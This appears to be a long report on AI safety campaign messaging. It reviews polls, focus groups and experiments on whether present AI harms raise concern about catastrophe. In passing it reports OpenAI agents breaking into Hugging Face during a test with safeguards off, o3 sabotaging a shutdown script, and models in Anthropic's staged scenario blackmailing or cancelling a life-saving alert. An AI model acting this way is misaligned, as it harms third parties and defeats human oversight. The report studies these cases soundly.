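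The number of victims also has to be stated carefully. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) names Modal, a company that rents out computing power, as a second firm that the agents hacked. OpenAI's later report says the agents got into an application belonging to one of Modal's customers, and quotes Modal as saying that its own platform was not compromised.

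Accounts like these kept changing for weeks. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach notes that OpenAI added facts after its first statement, and argues that corrections should be dated so readers can see what changed and why. For the same reason, campaigners should give the date of the account they rely on. Dubach reports OpenAI's statement that its next model, Astra, was not involved. According to the technical report, a model from the same family was behind some of the later activity inside OpenAI.

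Leaving out OpenAI's side makes the story more dramatic but easier to discredit. A fair short version would still be alarming, and OpenAI could not object to it: "During a hacking test with some safeguards switched off, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in breaking into a real company without permission. OpenAI says the main model involved was never meant for release."

### Demonstrations staged for an audience

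Before July, campaigners had few real incidents of this kind and relied on staged ones. Palisade Research, for example, tests how AI systems evade human control and shows the results to policymakers and the public. In a 2025 experiment, it gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that a script would shut down the computer partway through. OpenAI's o3 sometimes sabotaged the script, even when told to allow the shutdown.

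Ladish now focuses on explaining such findings to people outside the field. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that he appeared in a viral video with Senator Bernie Sanders and in the trailer for a documentary, *The AI Doc*, which has 5.8 million views on YouTube. He told an audience of online creators in Berkeley that he had practised on strangers in bars, airports and taxis. He said that telling them "I think we might all die" worked better than using the field's technical vocabulary, which meant nothing to them.

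The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects to make AI safety content and plans to spend $100,000 a month. ControlAI's own YouTube videos drew just over 8,000 views across 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration with an established creator drew 1.6 million.

The same Berkeley event produced an example of what can go wrong. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel called Species, had made a video about Anthropic's blackmail experiment, and hardly anyone watched it. He replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", and it reached 10 million views. The new word had some basis, because in one version of the experiment many models cancelled an emergency alert that would have saved a trapped executive. But the executive was fictional, and Anthropic called the scenario extremely contrived. Someone who saw only the title would think an AI had murdered a person or tried to.

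An honest demonstration has an advantage over an accident because researchers can repeat it. They can change the instructions, try other models and count how often the behaviour appears, which they cannot do with the events of July. The weakness of a demonstration is that the researchers choose the conditions. If they tried fifty scenarios and showed only the most frightening, the audience learns little about how the system usually behaves. A presenter should therefore say how many set-ups the researchers tried, how often the system misbehaved and what instructions it had. Staged and real cases also support each other. The break-in makes it harder to dismiss the experiments as artificial, and since similar behaviour appears in experiments, one company's network is less likely to be the whole explanation for the break-in.

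### How people used the break-in

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, called the break-in "a major warning shot" on her blog Planned Obsolescence, and added that it might be the last one. This was her personal opinion, and the joint report doesn't go that far. Other safety advocates soon began citing the incident, and researchers have since tested the story on focus groups. PauseAI's playbook for spokespeople was already in circulation a month before the break-in, so it doesn't include the incident.

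On 28 July more than a thousand employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Many people assume the break-in, made public a week earlier, prompted the letter. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* says the signatories' worry "stopped being abstract" with the break-in, and the Center for AI Safety says the break-in demonstrated the risks the letter warns about.

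The letter is about the automation of AI research, which could speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. It never mentions Hugging Face. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz) reproduces the full text along with endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which mentions the break-in. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the signatures and comments posted on the code-sharing site GitHub, preserves 70 public comments from the first day. The only one that mentions the break-in is by Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, who called it a "clear and undeniable warning sign". Dawn Song, a vice-president at Meta, cited ExploitGym as evidence of what agents can do but didn't mention what had happened when OpenAI ran it.

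The timing probably helped the letter get attention, and may have persuaded some people to sign. A campaigner would still be wrong to say that a thousand insiders asked for a slowdown because of the Hugging Face incident, since they gave a different reason and didn't ask for a slowdown. CNN's headline, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), makes the second mistake, while The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* correctly says that the letter calls for neither a stop nor a pause. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* gives a sensible reason for asking so early, which is that coordinating a slowdown takes a long time, so waiting until one is needed would be too late.

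The signatories say that society may need time to address "emerging risks". Nate Soares of MIRI suspects that they mean the end of humanity but want readers to think of models breaking out of tests and hacking companies. Mowshowitz agrees that the phrase is deliberately ambiguous and approves, because the ambiguity let more people sign. The additional signatures are a real benefit, but the ambiguity also means that nobody can count the signatures as support for either meaning.

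Company leaders also connected the incidents to the pace of AI development. Sam Altman said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that the world might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep expanding at top speed for much longer, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). These statements are useful to campaigners because they come from people with a lot to lose from a slowdown, though some critics regard such warnings as hype. Others in the industry disagreed. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed the letter, Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival laboratories' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

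Politicians went furthest in arguing from the incident to catastrophic risk. In a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the lawmakers behind what they call the three strongest state laws on advanced AI call the agents' behaviour a "warning shot" and say coordinated pacing is probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) describes separate inquiries reflecting concern about AI escaping human control. According to Kapko's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (2026), Josh Hawley, the Republican who had questioned the bereaved parents a year earlier, called OpenAI's decisions "reckless" and cited recent warnings about existential risk in support of his inquiry.

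### What had changed by December 2026

OpenAI was the first to act, blocking ExploitGym on 20 July and stopping all training and use of the research model five days later. Its longer plan covers containment, monitoring, alignment and incident handling. After the September incident, it said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards. These pauses were presumably expensive, but they were one company's decisions, and OpenAI can reverse them at any time.

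Several proposals would have outsiders check the companies. METR wants developers to track such incidents and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The LessWrong reader who quoted the dissenting agent wants the law to require this and to give investigators the access that American investigators get after a plane crash. The government obtained something weaker. In September the heads of six companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal and external auditors, and Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) stresses that it is voluntary.

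Hawley held a Senate hearing on "rogue AI" on 30 September. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Altman declined to attend. Hawley proposed liability as the remedy: "if you break it, you pay for it." The day before the hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had sued OpenAI in California. The group wants an order forbidding OpenAI and its agents to enter other people's computers without permission, but is not seeking damages. OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

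Associated Press reported on 4 December that Congress had passed no law in response. Democrats will control Congress from January and want rules for AI, but they expect resistance from Trump. One of the first hearings they plan is about people misusing AI, rather than agents exceeding their instructions. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* reports that government auditors found four leading chatbots would produce plans for terrorist attacks when asked.

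Most of these measures would make tests safer or make companies pay for damage. They could do something to prevent catastrophe, since a laboratory that can't contain today's agents is unlikely to contain stronger ones. But better containment doesn't change what a system will try to do. Outside audits could help more if auditors examine how models behave as well as how companies guard them. Pacing is the response aimed most directly at catastrophe, but so far its supporters have mostly asked for the tools to make it possible.

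OpenAI has encrypted the research model and restricted access to it, which is sensible for a system that broke into another company. But METR's investigators could not run the model, and until someone can do so under tight security, nobody will be able to test whether it would have stopped if the harm had been worse.

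## Testing whether a present harm raises concern about catastrophe

To show that hearing about a present harm raises concern about catastrophe, a campaigner needs evidence that people who heard about the harm are now more worried about catastrophe than they would otherwise have been. Most of her evidence will be weaker. Even if nearly everyone at a public meeting raises a hand when she asks who is worried about losing control of AI, some of them came because they were already worried, and people who have just heard a frightening story can tell which answer she is hoping for.

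### What a sound test needs

A researcher can test whether a present harm raises concern about catastrophe by randomly assigning people to read about one, such as a deepfake scam, or to join a control group that reads something unrelated of about the same length. Random assignment spreads anxious people, sceptics and AI enthusiasts roughly evenly between the groups, so if their answers about catastrophic risk differ afterwards, the story is probably the reason.

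The researcher then has to ask about the harm and about catastrophe separately. Suppose the story raises the average answer to "How worried are you about AI?" from 5 to 6 out of 10. The researcher can't tell from this whether readers became more worried about catastrophe or only about scams. If answers to separate questions showed that worry about scams rose by 2 points and worry about catastrophe by 0.1, almost none of the added worry about scams would have carried over to catastrophe.

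Experiments on other subjects show that two such measures can give very different results. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), people used an AI system to write stories about their own lives under different policies on either science funding or satellite cybersecurity. One control group used the system to write about something unrelated. Compared with the unrelated writing, the personal stories made the risk feel closer by 0.80 standard deviations for science funding and 0.90 for satellites. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread.) Attitudes to policy moved by 0.67 standard deviations for satellites but only 0.10 for science funding, which is too little to distinguish from chance. Measuring only closeness would have missed this difference between the topics.

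Ratings are also poor at detecting diversion, because a person can raise all of them at once. Researchers could detect it more easily by asking people to rank their worries or divide a fixed budget among them, since giving deepfakes a higher priority would then mean giving something else a lower one.

A campaigner who bridges follows the story with an argument about catastrophe, so the most useful experiment for her has four groups. They would read something unrelated, the story alone, the argument alone, or the story followed by the argument. Suppose their average concern about catastrophe was 4.0, 4.1, 5.0 and 5.6 out of 10, respectively. The story would have had almost no effect by itself, but it would have made the argument more effective. If the last group had also scored 5.0, she could have left out the victim's story.

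Effects like these are usually small. A researcher needs about 1,600 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two groups, so an experiment with four groups needs more than 6,000 people. She should also survey the participants again a few weeks later, because concern that fades within days is of little use to a campaign.

No published experiment appears to have done all this with a present AI harm or tested the agent incidents of 2026.

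### What headlines about catastrophe do to other worries

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) comes closest to testing whether a present harm raises concern about catastrophe. It reports three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans recruited in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

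Participants in the three main groups read five headlines, each with a short opening text. One group read only about AI as an existential risk, another only about its immediate risks, and the third only about its benefits. A control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the quality of writing would be similar across groups.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits separately. They judged how capable AI was of causing each, how likely each was within ten years, and how large the impact would be if it happened, although not every study included all three measures. In a statistical check, answers about existential and immediate risks formed two distinct clusters, so people seem to have separate worries about them rather than one general unease about AI.

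Hoes and Gilardi wanted to settle a complaint from AI ethics advocates, that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that are already happening. The results they report are therefore the effects of the catastrophe headlines:

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change in rating | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
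| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate risks | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

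A p-value is the probability of seeing a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The adjusted version allows for the large number of hypotheses tested (69). Researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05.

The catastrophe headlines slightly increased how capable people thought AI was of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, or 7 per cent of its range. The only sign of distraction came in May, when people who had read those headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, a result that narrowly missed the threshold for statistical significance. The larger June study found no such fall. By a rough calculation from its published figures, any drop could have been at most about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale. The researchers are therefore right that they found no consistent evidence of distraction.

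Their other conclusion, that people are "much more concerned" with immediate risks, is less well supported. Participants rated existential risks as less likely than immediate ones, and AI as less capable of causing them, but they rated the potential impact of both about the same. Biased software and job losses already exist, so it is unsurprising that people think them more likely than the end of humanity. The University of Zurich's press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, presents this as a finding about alarm, which participants did not rate.

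Safety advocates welcomed the study. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, argues that explaining a new reason to fear AI seldom makes people less afraid of the others. It reads the researchers' chart as showing that catastrophe headlines clearly increased concern about present harms, but "clearly" is too strong because only the February result holds after the adjustment. The post also quotes Arvind Narayanan, the "normal technology" theorist, saying he had been wrong about distraction, though he says he changed his mind more than a year before the study appeared. A later review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), accepts the finding for individuals but points out that it leaves open what happens to funding and regulation.

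These results concern how reading about catastrophe affects concern about present harms, while transfer runs in the opposite direction. A reader of the LessWrong post objected that there was no strong reason to assume that what holds one way also holds the other. That is correct about the published results, but the experiments tested both directions. One group read only about present harms and then rated existential risks, so their answers would show whether any concern transferred. The article's chart plots the average ratings of every group in the June study, but the text gives no figure for transfer, and the regressions it reports are all for people who read about catastrophe.

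The researchers have put their data and code in the Harvard Dataverse, a public archive, so somebody could do the missing calculation in an afternoon, at unusually low cost to a funder. Until someone publishes the result, campaigners and their critics should not cite this study as proof that present harms do or do not lead people to worry about catastrophe.

Even that calculation would have limits. The headlines covered a mixture of harms, so a result could not show which ones affected people's concern. The last experiment ran in June 2024, four months before Sewell Setzer's mother sued Character.AI and two years before the Hugging Face break-in, so it covered neither event. Skimming five headlines for a survey is also a different experience from hearing a bereaved father speak.

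### One victim or a statistic

Psychologists have found that people respond more strongly to one particular person in trouble than to figures about thousands, which they call the *identifiable victim effect*. Charities rely on it when they print a photograph of one hungry child. Unlike extinction, deepfakes already have victims who can be named, so if the effect also applies to fear of AI, campaigners have a reason to use present harms whether or not those harms are evidence of catastrophic risk.

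Tabi Ward tested this for her honours thesis. She and her colleagues wrote short stories about four risks: biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and chemical weapons designed with AI. Each story came in two versions, one about a single victim and one with statistics on the size of the problem. ChatGPT drafted the stories, and the researchers edited them to keep length and tone consistent. They then asked 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia how concerned they were about AI risks, had each person read one story, and asked again.

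Concern rose after every story, but significantly more after the stories about one victim, which readers also rated as more vivid. Ward's team ran a *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, and found that vividness explained the difference.

The comparison between the two versions is the strong part of the study, because any rise in concern caused merely by asking twice would have been the same for both. The overall rise in concern is less secure, because the study had no comparison group that didn't read a story about AI.

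The vividness explanation is also uncertain. The researchers controlled which version a person read but not how vivid she found it. A reader frightened for some other reason, perhaps because she has a daughter the victim's age, might call the story vivid because it frightened her. Researchers could check this by writing two stories about the same victim, one full of concrete detail and one plain, and testing whether the detail alone makes a difference.

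The question about concern covered AI risks in general, and the team reports no separate result for catastrophe, so the data can't show whether concern transferred from the present harm to catastrophe. Someone who finished the chatbot story determined to keep her son off chatbots would look the same in the data as someone who had started to fear extinction. The identifiable victim effect might even work against the campaigner. If a reader's attention stays on a particular girl, the reader may want justice for that girl, which a law against sexual deepfakes would provide.

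The most effective of the four stories was about an individual victim of a nerve agent that AI had helped to design. It was invented and set in the future, while the other three came from news reports. Its subject was also more lethal than theirs, so the result can't show that invented stories work better than true ones. But it does suggest that a writer can make a future danger vivid by describing a victim, without using a real family's grief. The writer would have to label the story as invented, and nobody has tested how much of the effect would remain with the label.

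### Answering people who say "not yet"

A present harm might also persuade people by removing an objection. In 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities asked Americans about the Center for AI Safety's statement that extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 31 per cent disagreed, and Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts their reasons. The most common reason, given by 36 per cent of those who disagreed, was that other problems matter more. Another 23.4 per cent didn't believe that AI would cause extinction, and 21.6 per cent thought that AI was not a threat yet.

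Some of the people in that last group judged AI by the devices they owned. One wrote, "I can't even get Siri to reliable dictate my text messages". Another person in the group had written a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and noted that 39 years had passed. The researchers were struck by how many people thought it obvious that if AI cannot cause extinction now, nobody needs to worry about it now.

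A present harm ought to persuade these people, but there are fewer of them than campaigners might hope. They made up 21.6 per cent of the 31 per cent who disagreed, or about one in fifteen of everyone surveyed. Most of them were also talking about what AI can do, and a faked photograph is a poor answer to that. A smaller group, 8.8 per cent of those who disagreed, believed that AI would stay under human control, often because they thought it could do only what people program it to do. An incident in which agents knowingly went beyond their task is direct evidence against that belief, if the listener accepts the description.

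In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious tried something similar with Americans, using *dial tests*, in which people turn a dial to show their reactions as they listen to a script. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

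The researchers began with a theory of bridging. They expected a speaker would first have to raise worries people already had, use the credibility she gained to introduce catastrophic risk, and then turn to regulation. In the July script, the case for taking catastrophe seriously rested on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, whose companies build AI. Liberals found this argument fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

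For the August sessions Engagious replaced the executives with the Hugging Face break-in. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says that dangers which had seemed like conjecture in July now seemed real. The order it recommends has four stages:

1. Current problems, such as lost jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and loss of privacy.
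2. An emerging problem, the Hugging Face break-in.
3. Future problems, in which people use AI to cause a catastrophe or to gain control over others, or AI itself becomes a threat to humans.
4. Specific remedies, including government testing, compulsory reporting of incidents and a "kill switch" for emergencies.

Engagious concludes that a speaker needs a "real world example of actual harm" to make catastrophe plausible. But under its theory, speakers already started from present-day concerns, and job losses and harm to children are real harms too. The August script added a case of AI systems acting against the wishes of the people running them. If the result is sound, familiar harms got people to listen but didn't persuade the conservatives, while this different kind of incident did. Campaigns about jobs or deepfakes alone may therefore fail to persuade similar audiences that catastrophe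 is plausible.

The result may not be sound, though, because Engagious changed several things at once. Besides adding Hugging Face and dropping the executives, it acknowledged that the danger sounds like science fiction and replaced a weak argument that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising. Listeners in August brought up *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Star Trek*, and Engagious itself suspects that the new wording prompted these references. Some conservatives may have liked the new script better because it no longer relied on their trust in Sam Altman.

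There was also no control group, and people in a focus group hear each other's reactions, so one participant's horror can influence the rest. Engagious gives no dial scores or group sizes, so readers can't tell how large a "sizable" effect was. It also doesn't say who paid for the work, which matters more because the document calls its own side's script "pro-safety" and dismisses the opposing script as full of weak arguments. A campaigner who wants to rely on the findings should ask Engagious for the full scripts and the name of whoever commissioned the work.

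Part of what alarmed people in August may also have been wrong. According to Engagious, the Hugging Face story included a model "engaging in deception". Wijk and colleagues, whose report came out six days after the last session, found no case in which the agents named a human as the target in their notes. The break-in is alarming without the claim that the agents were deceiving people, but nobody has tested how well a script without that claim works.

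In July, participants supported all six policies Engagious proposed, whether or not they were worried about catastrophe. Support for regulation therefore doesn't show that a present harm has raised concern about catastrophe, though campaigners often treat it as if it does.

Other researchers have studied arguments that don't cite a present harm. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. It asked the audience, before and after the talk, how great they thought the existential risk from AI was, how confident they were, and how high a priority it should be. A before-and-after survey of one audience can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of being asked twice. But the same questions would suit an experiment on whether a present harm raises concern about catastrophe, if one group heard the arguments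 with a victim's story and another heard them without it.

### Polls before and after the summer of 2026

Polls could show whether concern about catastrophe rose when the agent incidents became public, but only if a pollster had asked the same question before and after, and the published polls mostly ask different ones. Polls also can't show why anyone is worried.

Polls that asked different questions can easily be mistaken for a trend. In June 2026, a month before OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in, the polling company Verasight surveyed 1,690 Americans. Nine in ten were concerned about cyberattacks on hospitals, power grids and other infrastructure, and similar shares were concerned about AI systems becoming impossible to control, according to Qazinform's *Americans support stronger AI oversight, new survey finds*. In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial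 Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. The lower figure doesn't show that the break-in reassured people, because a system that nobody can control is not the same thing as a threat to human survival. In May 2023, Meyer (2023), in *Most Americans see A.I. as an existential threat*, reported that 61 per cent thought AI could threaten humanity. The 12-point difference between that figure and Quinnipiac's doesn't show a rise either, because people can think a danger is possible without being concerned about it.

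Concern reportedly fell from 67 to 36 per cent, although the Seismic Foundation has said that it held at about 60 per cent. Both accounts could be true if they rely on different questions. For example, if 67 per cent were at least somewhat concerned in one survey and 36 per cent were very concerned in another, the drop could appear without anyone changing their mind. Campaigners should quote these figures only if they can provide the question wording, survey dates and answer options behind them.

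Reuters and Ipsos have repeatedly polled Americans on whether AI is having a negative impact on society. In the poll that ended on 20 September, 39 per cent thought it was, up from 36 per cent in August and the highest since the series began in March, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. But the September poll had 1,277 respondents, and if the August sample was about the same size, chance alone could easily produce a 3-point gap. August is also a poor baseline, because OpenAI had already made its admission in July. The question is also about AI's impact now, so a person who lost her job to a chatbot could answer "negative" without having thought about catastrophe.

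Pew Research Center has a longer series, and its *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that Americans have become more concerned over the years about the growing use of AI in daily life. This too is general concern, and it was rising before anyone had heard of the Hugging Face agents, so a campaigner can't attribute all of a later increase to them.

In Verasight's figures, nearly nine in ten people already call themselves concerned about losing control of AI, so a new incident could raise that number only slightly. Future tests could better detect a rise in concern by asking how likely people think a catastrophe is, on a scale from 0 to 100, or where they rank it among the country's problems. The best evidence would come from interviewing the same people before and after an incident. Pollsters can't know in advance when an incident will happen, but they could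 ask a fixed panel the same questions every month.

High figures can also come from questions that are easy to agree with. Eight in ten Americans want AI kept under human control, according to the AP-NORC poll in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), but a person can want that without believing there is any danger of losing control. The AI Policy Institute, which advocates regulation, paired most policy options in its June survey with the strongest objection to each, which made agreement harder. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports that support for oversight persisted across different wordings. This makes the support more credible but doesn't show what people were afraid of.

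When pollsters ask what people fear about AI, the answers are mixed. In the Quinnipiac poll, Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI threatening humans. JUST Capital asked people who support a pause in AI development, as PauseAI does, which concern they most wanted addressed. Data privacy and security came first with 21 per cent, and 20 per cent chose AI safety, loss of control or AI causing harm, so about four in five chose something else.

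## Deciding whether to open with the present harm or with extinction

A speaker can open with a present harm that already worries her audience and raise extinction later, or open with extinction and accept that many people will stop listening. Researchers have tested which opening people respond to, and campaigners have tried both. It is much harder to find out how many people who become interested because of a present harm later worry about catastrophe.

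### Why an audience might turn away from extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues, whose comparison of Google searches drew attention to the Raine case, make the most detailed argument for opening with a present harm. They name three psychological barriers to talking about extinction, one of which is fear of death. According to terror management theory, people reminded of their own mortality defend themselves by clinging to their existing beliefs and dismissing the reminder. They suggest people will react this way to a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies", the title of a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

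Another barrier is *exponential growth bias*, the tendency to underestimate anything that keeps doubling. An ability that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year and 512-fold in three years. Most people would guess far less, so a forecast that depends on such growth sounds like fantasy. The last barrier is the *self-reference effect*. People take in information better when they can connect it to their own lives, which is hard to do with an AI takeover because nobody has lived through one.

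Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence of these effects in messages about AI. Terror management theory is also less secure than it once looked. In 2022, 21 laboratories repeated one of its best-known experiments in a project called Many Labs 4 and did not find the effect. Nor does the theory fit well with the rest of the paper, in which Trippenbach and colleagues recommend stories about dead children and call the public's response to them extraordinary. Perhaps the only deaths people avoid thinking about are their own. If so, a speaker could describe a catastrophe through somebody else's death, as Tabi Ward's team did with its invented victim of a nerve agent.

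Trippenbach and colleagues address one counterexample themselves. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, affected both public opinion and policy. They reply that its viewers knew what had happened to Hiroshima, and that many remembered bombed cities. If this is right, the problem with opening with extinction is more its lack of precedent than the fear it causes, and an incident such as the Hugging Face break-in provides a partial precedent.

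The other two barriers seem more solid, but opening with a present harm only postpones them, because the speaker must still connect the victim's story to a takeover by far more capable systems.

### How Americans ranked eighteen messages

To test their argument, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health, and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions. Every question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the most and least compelling.

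This technique is *best-worst scaling*, also known as MaxDiff. People who rate messages one at a time tend to give them all high marks, and forcing a choice separates them. Suppose 100 people see the same four messages and choose as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Message about | Most compelling | Least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 40 | 10 | +30 |
| Children | 35 | 10 | +25 |
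| Weapons | 15 | 25 | −10 |
| Extinction | 10 | 55 | −45 |

In its simplest form, the score is the number of "most" choices minus "least" choices. The scores always add up to zero, so some message has to score poorly even if all four are excellent. The table would also look the same whether every message could persuade 60 people to write to their senator or none could persuade anybody.

In the real survey, jobs scored best on average, children came second and existential risk came last. People saw each message about 3,500 times in total, so chance is not the main worry. The abstract's claim that existential risk was the weakest theme "across all demographics" is too strong. In the detailed results, that theme came last or second last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

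Wording could also matter more than the ranking suggests. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, did so badly that it lowered the whole theme's average from zero. Trippenbach and colleagues found that a message's theme mattered more than its style, but they tried only three ways of talking about extinction.

Weapons of mass destruction did better than extinction, particularly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. An AI-designed pathogen is also a catastrophic risk, so a campaigner can apparently open with a catastrophe that has a human culprit and face less of a disadvantage than if she opened with extinction.

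People are also poor judges of what will move them. *Tell don't ask* (Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters, 2026) reports a field trial with the climate protest group Extinction Rebellion on more than 350,000 Facebook users in three cities. Shreedhar says in LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* that people had asked for gentle, polite messages, but urgent ones telling them what to do worked better. Seismic's focus groups hint at a similar gap between caring and acting, since people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

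The survey didn't test bridging, because nobody read about jobs and then answered questions about catastrophe. The results therefore can't show whether concern about one would transfer to the other. For that step, Trippenbach and colleagues rely on an analogy with environmental policy, where separate worries about clean air, biodiversity and energy eventually merged into one cause. They rightly call the analogy a heuristic and not a prediction, but their conclusion that engagement "must begin" with familiar harms is much stronger than a ranking of messages can support.

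Two of the paper's four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, one for the campaign agency Blue State and one for a think tank, the Centre for Future Generations. Seismic and Blue State run campaigns of the kind the paper recommends, so they have an interest in the answer. But the authors say that warnings of extinction did move them to act, and they had to conclude that they were unusual.

### Social Change Lab's trial in Britain

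Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, has since tested 11 arguments about AI in a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults. The arguments covered topics including job losses, biased algorithms, surveillance and extinction. ZNetwork's *The data center fight is going global* gives the lab's main results. The argument about AI's effect on the environment made people most willing to act. Job losses, which people mention most often unprompted, ranked much lower, and extinction came last.

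This brings the evidence closer to mobilisation. In its funding proposal on Manifund, a site where donors pay for research projects, the lab planned to show different harms to different groups of people. It would then record both what they said they would do and what they did, such as signing a petition or joining a campaign.

A forum post about the trial gives scores on an index of willingness to act: 100 for environmental harms, 58 for jobs, 38 for harm to relationships and 14 for extinction. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the lab set the strongest argument at 100 and scored the others relative to it. The 14 for extinction therefore probably doesn't mean that 14 per cent of people were willing to act, because on that reading everyone who read about the environment would have been willing.

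How bad a score of 14 is depends on what the index counts as zero. Suppose willingness to act averages 3.0 out of 7 among people who read no argument and 3.5 among people who read the environmental argument. If the index sets 3.0 as 0 and 3.5 as 100, the extinction argument's 14 means an average of 3.07, and the index's full range covers only half a point. If zero means no willingness at all, the extinction argument left people only about a seventh as willing to act as the environmental one did. A campaigner who quotes the score should also give the underlying averages.

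More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, according to the same post. A signature is more impressive than an answer on a scale, but the figure combines everyone in the trial, whatever they had read, and a campaigner needs a separate figure for each argument.

If the lab divided people equally among the 11 arguments, each group had about 315 members. Groups of that size are large enough to detect a difference of a little over a fifth of a standard deviation between two arguments. The gap between the environment and extinction arguments may well be bigger than that, but arguments with similar scores could easily switch ranks if the study were repeated.

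Extinction came last in both studies, which is the most secure result here. The studies agree less about what works best, partly because they compared different things. Seismic had no message about the environment, and the trial apparently had no separate argument about children and AI companions. The news also affects how people respond. In the week when the scandal over Grok's sexualised pictures peaked, many more participants wrote angrily about child safety. Both studies came before the Hugging Face break-in.

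Anger, rather than fear or anxiety, was most closely associated with willingness to act. Data centres are an easy target for anger because a company wants to build one, a council has to decide, and residents can turn up and object. Extinction risk gives residents no comparable local decision to contest. ZNetwork reports that Seattle's council received more than 96,000 emails before the city adopted a moratorium on data centres. But anger, like vividness in Ward's study, may accompany the effect without causing it.

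Social Change Lab has a possible conflict of interest, because the Climate Emergency Fund is among the recent funders it lists on Manifund. The fund has put more than a third of its 2026 grants into groups that organise around data centres and AI, and the lab's article cites the trial while urging other funders to do the same. The lab registered its plans for the trial in advance, which limits how far this conflict could affect the results, but not its choice of which results to publicise. Its enthusiasm for local protests against data centres is also a change of emphasis. A year earlier, in Waging Nonviolence, it had regretted that campaigns against particular AI harms remained "disparate and localized" and did not address the larger risks.

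### What campaigners found when they tried it

One PauseAI organiser used to favour starting with present harms. He thought that people who backed a pause for any reason would eventually come to worry about extinction, much as people who become vegan for the environment often come to care about animals. He got the organisers of a roughly 80,000-member Facebook group for artists opposed to generative AI to share PauseAI's material, but nobody took it up. A few media campaigns about copyright did little better. After thinking it over for about a year, he concluded that PauseAI should lead with extinction in everything it does.

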